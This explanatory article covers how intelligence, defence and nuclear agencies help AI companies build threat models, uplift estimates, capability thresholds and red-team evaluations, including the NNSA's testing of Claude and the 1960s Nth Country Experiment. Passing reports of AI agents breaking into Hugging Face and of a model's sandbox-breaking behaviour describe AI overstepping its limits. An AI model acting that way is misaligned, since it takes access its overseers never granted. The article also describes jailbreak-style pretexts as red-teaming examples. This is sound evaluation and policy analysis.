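# Government and national-security expertise in AI threat modelling and evaluation

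## What do governments know about dangerous technologies that AI companies do not?

Intelligence, defence, nuclear and biosecurity agencies have spent decades dealing with technologies that can both help and harm. Since about 2024, some of them have used that experience to help AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models, work out who might misuse a model, how, and which tests would reveal the danger. This work combines the companies' knowledge of their models with the agencies' knowledge of weapons, hostile states and armed groups, and how past attempts to cause mass harm succeeded or failed, much of which the agencies keep secret.

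### Basic terms

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI model would help people steal bicycles. It starts with a threat model, which is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and what would stop them. One entry might describe a teenager with ten minutes and no tools, who has to find an unattended bicycle, open the lock, ride away and find a buyer. A better lock would stop him, and a passer-by might. Another entry might describe a gang that has a van and an angle grinder and needs no advice about locks. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the US government's AI testing centre, gives each entry four parts: the actor, the chain of tasks that ends in harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. The same capability can appear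 in several entries, because a criminal organisation and a state would use it differently.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They include refusals that the company trains into the model and classifiers, which are automated filters that label conversations as, for example, concerning or harmless. To evaluate the model in the bicycle case, testers could ask it fifty questions about locks and have a locksmith mark the answers. They could also try red teaming, which means acting as an adversary who tries to misuse or break the system. If the model refuses to answer questions about lock-picking, a red-teamer might pose as an owner who has lost his key. The pose is hard to detect because knowledge of locks is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic, which develops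 the Claude models, gives nuclear physics as a serious example, since the same principles underlie power reactors and bombs.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have:

uplift = (chance of success with existing tools and the model) − (chance of success with existing tools alone)

If 30 of 100 novices can open a lock with the help of a web search, and 42 of another 100 can do it with a web search and an AI model, the model's uplift is 12 percentage points. A model could pass a locksmith's exam and still provide almost no uplift if novices can already find every answer on a video site. Red-team exercises often miss this because, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), they end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with conventional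 tools. Uplift can also be negative, when bad advice wastes novices' time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

To write a threat model for a nerve agent or a nuclear device, an AI company would have to identify the actors, the difficult steps and the existing barriers, and it lacks most of the information needed to do so. If it guesses wrong, even a rigorous test can measure the wrong thing. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, making the same point about government testers: "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them."

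### The agencies

The main bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom are these:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, gathers signals intelligence and protects national-security computer systems. Under Executive Order 14409 its director also judges which AI models exceed a classified threshold of hacking capability.
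- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential services to defend their networks.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and had its present name by October 2026.
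- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models and their safeguards for the British government.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and advises the country on cyber defence.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the British Ministry of Defence, including work at Porton Down on protection against chemical and biological weapons.

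CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement body with no weapons or intelligence operations of its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on the rest. Much of that coordination runs through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists founding members including the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, which are government-owned research sites such as Los Alamos. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. In Britain the ties are partly personal. UK AISI works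 with the NCSC, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025.

### What the agencies hold

Government agencies intercept communications, recruit informants and examine seized material, none of which companies may lawfully do themselves. This helps them learn which groups want to cause mass harm, which of those groups employ people with the necessary skills, and what they have tried. The NCSC's *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (2024) is a published example. Its analysts combined classified intelligence with industry and public sources, sorted attackers into three bands from highly capable states down to opportunistic criminals, and estimated how much AI would help each band over two years. They expected the least skilled attackers to gain most in phishing, from a low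 base. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, cites both this assessment and the US intelligence community's annual one. Intelligence also helps identify who might steal a model. FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

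Weapons programmes also produce technical knowledge that isn't in textbooks, such as which design choices work, which errors cause years of delay, and which innocent-looking questions reveal that the person asking is close to a working device. Without this knowledge, an evaluator can't tell whether a model's confident page on weapon design is dangerous or nonsense. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists this among the main difficulties of the field, since information about some risks "may be closely guarded" and developers may lack access to the experts who have it. The NNSA used such knowledge during a year of red teaming Claude to draw up a list of indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier.

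Some questions call for tests that are dangerous. A company cannot hire novices to see whether a model helps them make a volatile agent, and the institute warns in its draft that realistic imitation of an attacker may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". Governments have built facilities and developed methods for the closest safe substitutes. The national laboratories at Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia keep decades of archived scientific data, and CSIS describes supercomputers there, including Venado and El Capitan, that can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects in three dimensions. The United States has relied on such simulations since it stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. CSIS discusses the machines mainly as a source of new data for training AI, but in an evaluation a physicist could also use them to check whether a design would work without anyone building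 it.

Governments also have long experience governing research that can be used for both good and harm. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) recall the early nuclear era, when states set up non-proliferation and arms control agreements and even rival powers cooperated to maintain them. Governance has been less straightforward in biology. In 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board on biosecurity first asked that the methods not be published, then supported publication of revised papers in March 2012. That same month, the government told federal agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen named pathogens and toxins.

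This history gives governments a sense of where controls are effective. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that restrictions on physical dual-use materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model. An official who has spent years tracking enriched uranium knows how much a would-be bomb-maker still lacks after reading good instructions. But nuclear controls worked by restricting scarce materials, and software is easy to copy. Generous and his co-authors at Los Alamos conclude that preventing access to what AI can reveal "seems impossible at the moment".

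### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government restricts, by law or order, to people with a clearance and a need to know. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defined three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The British levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

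A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with information up to a given level of classification. Investigators first check the person's background, including their finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Someone with a clearance may see a particular item only if they also need it for an official task. A hacking specialist with a Top Secret clearance, for example, is not entitled to see warhead drawings unless their work requires it. Intelligence agencies further restrict material that could expose an informant or a method of interception by dividing it into compartments, and they approve people for each compartment separately.

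Information ordinarily becomes classified when an authorised official decides that it should, but nuclear weapons information falls under a different law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the nuclear material for them, are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, until the government declassifies them. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, called Q and L, for this category. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by an author who had worked without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the rule binds private citizens. Read literally, the definition would also cover a correct weapon design produced by an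 AI model.

The rules also cover buildings and computers. Staff may handle highly classified material only in facilities that an agency has inspected and accredited. These have controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and a ban on personal phones. The computers need approval too, and those that hold nuclear weapons data are on closed networks with no internet connection. AI models normally run in commercial data centres, so a test that involves secrets requires moving the model into an approved environment. The NNSA did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no model of that class had run in a top secret environment before.

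### What the companies hold

The US Defense Department had a large part in developing nuclear weapons, the internet and microprocessors, so the government knew directly how they worked. Private firms, by contrast, built the leading AI models and hold them, including versions the public has never seen. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that a model's first developer has the most insight into its design and basic capabilities. Agencies see an unreleased model when a company agrees to show it. NIST reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased.

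Computing power is the next asset, but the national laboratories are weaker here than their supercomputers suggest. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, but Generous and colleagues complain that the national-security world has little ability to use the most powerful models across its important tasks. They mainly blame a lack of computing infrastructure, along with slow policy and procurement. For scale, they cite talks between Microsoft and OpenAI about a single computer costing $100 billion. They say the United States was often first to disruptive breakthroughs for most of the past eighty years, but the laboratories no longer work on a scale that would protect the country from technical surprise.

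Companies also keep records of what people ask their models. Anthropic runs its nuclear classifier on live Claude traffic, which no agency could do without the company. Companies can learn about hostile states from these records too. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it had found on its own service and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But when someone downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, the developer cannot see how it is used.

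The specialists who can train, modify and probe these models also mostly work for the companies. CAISSI has some of them, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, but it is small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times. By either estimate, the United States spends far less than Britain on its testing centre, despite having the leading AI companies.

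### What the companies concede

Several companies have said publicly that they cannot do national-security evaluations alone. Microsoft made the strongest claim in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), writing that such testing "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments" because CAISSI, UK AISI and the agencies behind them "uniquely" hold the expertise. It gave no example of a test it had tried and failed to complete alone. Anthropic has called the evaluation of nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone", and in a passage that CyberScoop quoted it credited governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. OpenAI lists government expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. Governments also depend on companies, and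 UK AISI describes the collaboration it needs as "two-way" in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

These statements deserve some caution, since nearly everyone who makes them has something to gain. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that federal experts with access to classified systems are better placed to do highly technical reviews. He was arguing that individual American states should not attempt them, and a single federal tester would suit OpenAI. Government bodies that stress how rare their expertise is are also making a case for their budgets.

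Governments clearly know things about nuclear weapons that AI companies do not, because the law keeps this information from people without a clearance. Their advantage is less obvious in hacking, where private security firms employ many skilled specialists and most techniques circulate openly. There, companies mainly lack knowledge of the attackers. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face threats from states that no single firm can handle, and that governments should share classified threat intelligence with them. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from several of their recommendations.

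## How does government knowledge enter an AI threat model?

Secret information about an armed group helps an AI evaluator only if it changes a threat model. It might add an actor, show that an actor has less money than outsiders assumed, or show that most people who try a particular step cannot get past it. An agency can sometimes share the conclusion as an estimate without revealing its source. Building a threat model from scratch shows where such estimates fit.

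### Building the model

Suppose an AI company is worried about a weapon that takes four steps to make and use. The company first lists the actors who might try, because every later estimate depends on who they are. A funded group with its own laboratory is much more likely to complete all four steps than a chemistry graduate working alone.

The company next has to consider intent, because far more people could attempt a mass killing than want to. Counting everyone with the right degree would badly overstate the danger, so the company needs the number of attempts over some period. Public records are a poor guide to this number because some plots end before anyone outside the police or an intelligence service hears of them.

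Resources are money, equipment, time and skilled helpers. They improve an actor's chances at each step and let the actor try again after failing. Someone with a 5% chance of completing a step in one attempt has about a 14% chance with three independent attempts.

The company then writes down the steps in order and estimates, for each actor, the chance of completing each one. The step with the lowest chance is the hardest. At every step it asks how much uplift the AI model provides. Last, it estimates the consequence, for example how many people would die if the whole chain succeeded. Put together, this gives:

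expected harm = sum over all actors of (attempts × probability of success × consequence)

probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that the actor completes a step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. Multiplying the average success rates instead would understate the risk if the same laboratory skill helps with two of the steps, because someone who has completed one would be more likely than average to complete the other.

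### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A lone actor has chances of success of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3 at the four steps. Their product is 0.00075, or about one in 1,300 attempts. The table shows what would happen if an AI model made success certain at one step and left the others unchanged.

| Step | Chance without AI | Overall chance if AI makes this step certain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
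| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 20 times |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 3.3 times |

Perfect help with step 1 can only double the overall chance of success, while perfect help with step 3 raises it twentyfold. Even raising step 3 from 0.05 to 0.1 would add as much risk as perfect help with step 1. So a company that wrote all its test questions about step 1 could see its model's score rise from 40% to 95% and learn very little about the danger. It would probably choose step 1, though, because easy steps tend to be the best documented, and a company with no weapons experience can write and mark questions about them.

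Deciding what to test therefore depends on knowing which step real attackers fail at. The evidence is contested. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments may create false security when they treat tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice, as the barrier. Suppose step 3 is such a skill and the true chance of completing it is 0.5. The lone actor then succeeds ten times as often as the company thought, even without AI, and step 2, which nobody has tested, is the hardest step.

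A company should not concentrate too heavily on the hardest step, though. A model that doubled the actor's chance of success at every step would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, nearly as much as perfect help with step 3 would, but a tester who looked at each step separately might call each improvement modest.

Summing over actors can also change which threat looks largest. Suppose there are 20 lone attempts in a decade and one attempt by a funded group, whose chances of success at the four steps are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and that any successful attempt kills 1,000 people. Without AI, the expected deaths are 15 from the lone actors and 90 from the group. If a model makes step 3 certain for everyone, the figures become 300 and 225. A company that looked only at the world before AI would design its tests around the group, even though the model has made the lone actors the larger threat.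 But suppose an intelligence agency knows, as no test of the model could show, that the real number of lone attempts is two. The expected deaths from lone actors with AI then fall to 30, and the company should worry about the group after all.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators can plan for attackers without having to estimate how often they will come. They use a design basis threat, which is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. It includes their numbers, training, weapons and vehicles, and whether they have an accomplice inside. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets one for commercial power plants, and the Energy Department sets its own for weapons sites.

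The method divides the work between people who know different things. Intelligence agencies report what hostile groups have done and could do. The regulator decides how much of this threat a site must be able to defend against. The site's operator designs fences, alarms and guard forces to meet that requirement, and a team of mock attackers then tries to get through them. The regulator publishes an outline of the threat but keeps the operational details from the public. The method appeals to AI companies mainly because an operator can work from the regulator's description of the threat without seeing the intelligence behind it.

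It also settles who is responsible for what. An American power company doesn't have to defend its reactors against a foreign army, because that is the state's job. But a site may be unprepared for anything outside the description, and the regulator has to notice when the description is out of date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its version after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

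AI companies already do something similar when they decide who might steal a model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in May 2025 the company excluded two kinds of employee from the attackers its main security standard had to stop: sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned from a threat model in which the weapons danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded version of the model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than through theft. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which defines each level by the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

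Anthropic drew these lines itself, whereas a nuclear regulator draws them using intelligence and imposes them on the operator, who would usually prefer to plan for a weaker attacker because guards are expensive. AI companies have the same incentive. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked specifications for "adversary-calibrated" red teaming second among the most cost-effective measures in AI security. A government agency could help write such a specification by describing the adversary, much as it does for a nuclear site.

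### The bioterrorism risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took the opposite approach and tried to assign a probability to each step of a biological attack. A presidential directive required it to work with other federal departments to assess the threat from biological weapons. Its analysts laid out branching scenarios that varied details such as which agent was used, how it was produced and where it was released. They gave the branches probabilities, multiplied these along each scenario and combined the results with estimates of the consequences, applying the formula above on a much larger scale.

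The department finished the first assessment in January 2006 and published its report that October. It also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identified "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results", needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. Its more fundamental objection was that the department had failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

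Analysts can assign a fixed probability of failure to a pump that fails once in 10,000 hours, but terrorists may study the defences and wait for a gap. If the defender blocks one route, terrorists become more likely to choose another, so the probabilities depend on the defence that the analyst is trying to evaluate.

The worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a lone actor can choose between two routes to the weapon. With AI help, the chance of success is 0.015 on route A, as in the table, and 0.005 on route B. Analysts who have studied past plots estimate that 80% of attackers choose A and 20% choose B, which makes the average chance 0.013. The company now trains its model to refuse all help with route A, where the chance falls back to 0.00075. Assuming the 80–20 split stays fixed, the company calculates a new average of 0.0016 and reports that it has cut the risk by 88%.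 But attackers who notice the refusals will move to route B, where their chance is 0.005, about three times the company's new average. Or they might take their questions about route A to another company's model.

Attackers may not always find the best remaining route, because they may not know the odds. Some groups may also stay with a weapon because it is frightening or because they have already spent years on it. Real behaviour presumably falls somewhere between the fixed split and perfect adaptation. Where it falls depends on the group, and an agency that has watched a group respond to setbacks is better placed to judge this than a company relying on calculations alone.

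The complaint about excessive detail also applies here. If each of the four step probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the overall chance could be anywhere from about 0.00005 to 0.012, which is too wide a range for any decision that depends on the exact figure. The twentyfold gain from step 3 is more reliable because it depends only on the estimate for that step. One well-founded estimate of how often people fail at the hardest step may therefore be more useful to a company than a complete model filled with guesses.

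DHS did not accept all of the criticism. After receiving the draft that January for a security check, it prepared its own technical review (DHS, 2008). It promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments, wording that let the department decide which recommendations qualified.

### From threat model to threshold

AI companies use capability thresholds instead of publishing estimates of expected harm like the one in the example. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company needs stronger safeguards. To write one, a company works backwards through its threat model. It picks an actor and a consequence, finds the obstacle that stops this actor today, and describes an AI model that would remove it.

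The US government's general guidance on this process is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse risk. NIST, the institute's parent body, released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented. The practices are voluntary and cover identifying, measuring and mitigating misuse risk throughout a model's life. The second version adds an appendix on measuring what models can do. The consultation closed in March 2025, the latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

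Government knowledge reaches companies here as a method. The four-part outline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists what a threat model should contain, but the developer has to find the content elsewhere. For a nerve agent, for example, the outline includes a place for the hardest step but offers little help in identifying that step.

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing its threat model into its thresholds. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.

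CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and here Anthropic is much more specific:

- The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes.
- The main barrier is scarce expertise, held by perhaps hundreds of specialists worldwide. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of such a specialist, all the way from designing the agent to spreading it.
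- The consequence is comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If a company compared each new model only with the one before, many small improvements could together remove the barrier without any one of them crossing a threshold.

This list includes every term of the risk formula except the number of attempts, which is the term an intelligence agency would know best. Anthropic writes that it has in mind teams "realistic for real-world threat actors", but judging what is realistic takes knowledge of real groups. Anthropic may also have to revise that judgement. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Each change in the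 assumed attacker changes the test, because a model that is useless to a government laboratory might still be very useful to five people with doctorates and a rented workshop.

OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking depends far less on the attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI says that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-protected systems through them, without a human directing each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes a second ability that triggers the safeguards: planning and carrying out a detailed and novel attack strategy with little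 or no human involvement.

In the formula, such a model raises the chance of success at every technical step and makes the user's own skill nearly irrelevant. OpenAI can therefore apply its threshold without deciding whether the user is an amateur or a foreign military. But someone still has to decide which systems count as well protected, and a company that has never defended a power grid may get this wrong. The NSA has a classified threshold for hacking capability, which companies cannot simply copy into their public frameworks.

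### From threshold to test

A threshold describes an ability in words, and the company has to turn it into something that testers can measure. In its System Card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Such judgements draw on exercises like the one whose results thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary from November 2026. Teams of experts used a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on difficult scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. One problem concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare earths. Both look like harmless stand-ins for weapons work.

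No report in this or any earlier exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, 13 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the rare earths problem. The model handled literature reviews and computational analysis well, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

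The results support different conclusions because they measure different things. Time saved is a kind of uplift, but the CB-2 threshold concerns whether a team could succeed at something that would otherwise need a rare specialist, and finishing an infeasible plan two weeks sooner doesn't make it feasible. The feasibility score is closer to what the threshold covers, and it supports Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed it. However, the score rates a written report, and the threshold also covers producing and spreading the agent.

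thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never said what score would have changed it. This is a fair complaint, since a company that chooses the pass mark after seeing the result can always pass. Anthropic has an answer of sorts. In October 2024 it stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance, on the grounds that such tests may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It now requires an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, using whatever evidence is best at the time. That is reasonable when tests go out of date every few months, but it means that a reader has to trust the people making the argument.

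To justify a pass mark, such as treating 6 out of 10 as the danger point, someone has to know how often plans of that quality work when people try to carry them out. Gekker and colleagues include this missing knowledge in their agenda, calling for analytical frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society. For weapons, most of the relevant experience belongs to people who have worked in or investigated weapons programmes. They could grade the answers and help choose the tasks, so that the test covers the step that stops real attackers.

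### Where outside experts come in

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how it chooses the threats it assesses and describes each one. The February 2026 report covers known chemical and biological weapons in the order described here, from the threat model to the model's capabilities and then the safeguards. Anthropic is open about how much depends on the threat model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight claims behind its assessment of misaligned models.

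Anthropic's own specialists draft these reports, and the company says it will "usually" seek feedback from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. A full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. But it based this on what it expected from future models, so it isn't obvious that any existing model has crossed the threshold.

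The rules for choosing reviewers are strict about financial and personal ties. Reviewers must also know how to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. They don't have to know anything about weapons or terrorist groups, although Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. They see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. If part of a threat model rested on classified information, a reviewer without a clearance would presumably have to take that part on trust.

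Outsiders also test the models directly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside bodies examined the model before its release, namely UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. UK AISI's involvement brings in government expertise at the end of the process. A tester who joins then can discover that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but may be too late to point out that the developer has been worrying about the wrong attacker.

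*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The April 2025 edition of the framework allowed the advisory group to ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence but did not require it to.

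Neither company has committed to checking its threat models with a government agency. Anthropic has promised that, if a model crosses CB-2, the company will identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, work out how governments could detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. It has not promised to ask agencies whether it has picked the right routes, although it has voluntarily sought their help on nuclear weapons.

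## What came of the nuclear weapons agency's work with Anthropic?

In 2024 the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The answer depends partly on what people can do without AI. The US government had studied that question sixty years earlier, when the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb from public sources.

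### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about which country would be next. They called this the Nth country problem because nobody knew how many more there would be. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the government's released records on Livermore's experiment. The laboratory recruited two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids and Selden liquid helium. None of them had training in hydrodynamics or in how neutrons spread through a material, both of which a bomb designer needs to understand.

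*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the experiment's rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified, and they could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments, provided the staff also kept to published techniques. The supervising committee and the support staff volunteered nothing. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, compared them to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the other way. The physicists had to put every question to the committee in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

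The team chose to design a plutonium bomb of the kind dropped on Nagasaki, although they admitted they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. They thought plutonium would serve a small country better in the long run, and they also found it the more interesting problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than interesting physics.

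The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test, and the committee held a party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

The experiment covered only the design, and its rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. An appendix to the laboratory's summary estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The experiment's three salaries were negligible by comparison.

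### Would the bomb have worked?

According to Dobson, Frank told the physicists after their last briefing at Livermore that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Wellerstein (2012) doubts this in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noting that the published summary contains no sign that anyone but the physicists expected the design to perform as predicted. Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the team's numbers, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, compared with roughly 15 at Hiroshima.

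The government released the 1969 report after Wellerstein wrote, and it somewhat weakens his argument. In it, Frank explains that staff could freely say that the team had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. But censors have blacked out the yield, and the laboratory had asked for a "militarily significant" explosion, meaning one that would affect a small nation's foreign relations, without ever giving a figure. A bomb much weaker than Hiroshima's might therefore have qualified.

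### What it measured

In the uplift formula, the experiment helps estimate the chance of completing a single step with existing tools alone. It tested only one team, with no second team given extra help for comparison. That team's success rules out very little, because it could have happened even if such teams succeeded only 5% of the time.

The team was also unusual. Frank placed its members in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The team also had Livermore's computers and staff to do its calculations, which a group working in secret would lack.

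In one respect, however, the physicists had less help than a user of an AI model would have today. They reported that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. A library doesn't help much with that, and the committee refused to help. A chatbot will often tell users that their approach is wrong, even when they haven't asked. The experiment may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people could do with such a model.

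Audiences at the later briefings asked the physicists what they would now tell their spies to steal, and whether any document had been particularly misleading. The published report lists both questions, but the government still withholds the answers. Someone who knew those answers would have a good idea which responses from an AI model would save a bomb designer the most time. The NNSA employs people with the clearances to read such material.

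### Red teaming Claude

The NNSA began by testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios reported that the pilot ran until February 2025 and expanded to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. The testing covered radiological as well as nuclear risks. Wendin Smith, who led counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the NNSA, said the government needed to test for outputs that could pose either kind of risk. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

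The Top Secret environment protected the questions as well as the answers. A specialist who asks a model about a particular detail reveals that the detail matters, and a correct answer may be Restricted Data. On Anthropic's ordinary service, both would have been stored in the company's records.

According to Anthropic, the indicators that the NNSA drew up after a year of this work are meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read and use it. In principle, an indicator can describe a suspicious line of questioning without revealing why a weapons designer would find it useful.

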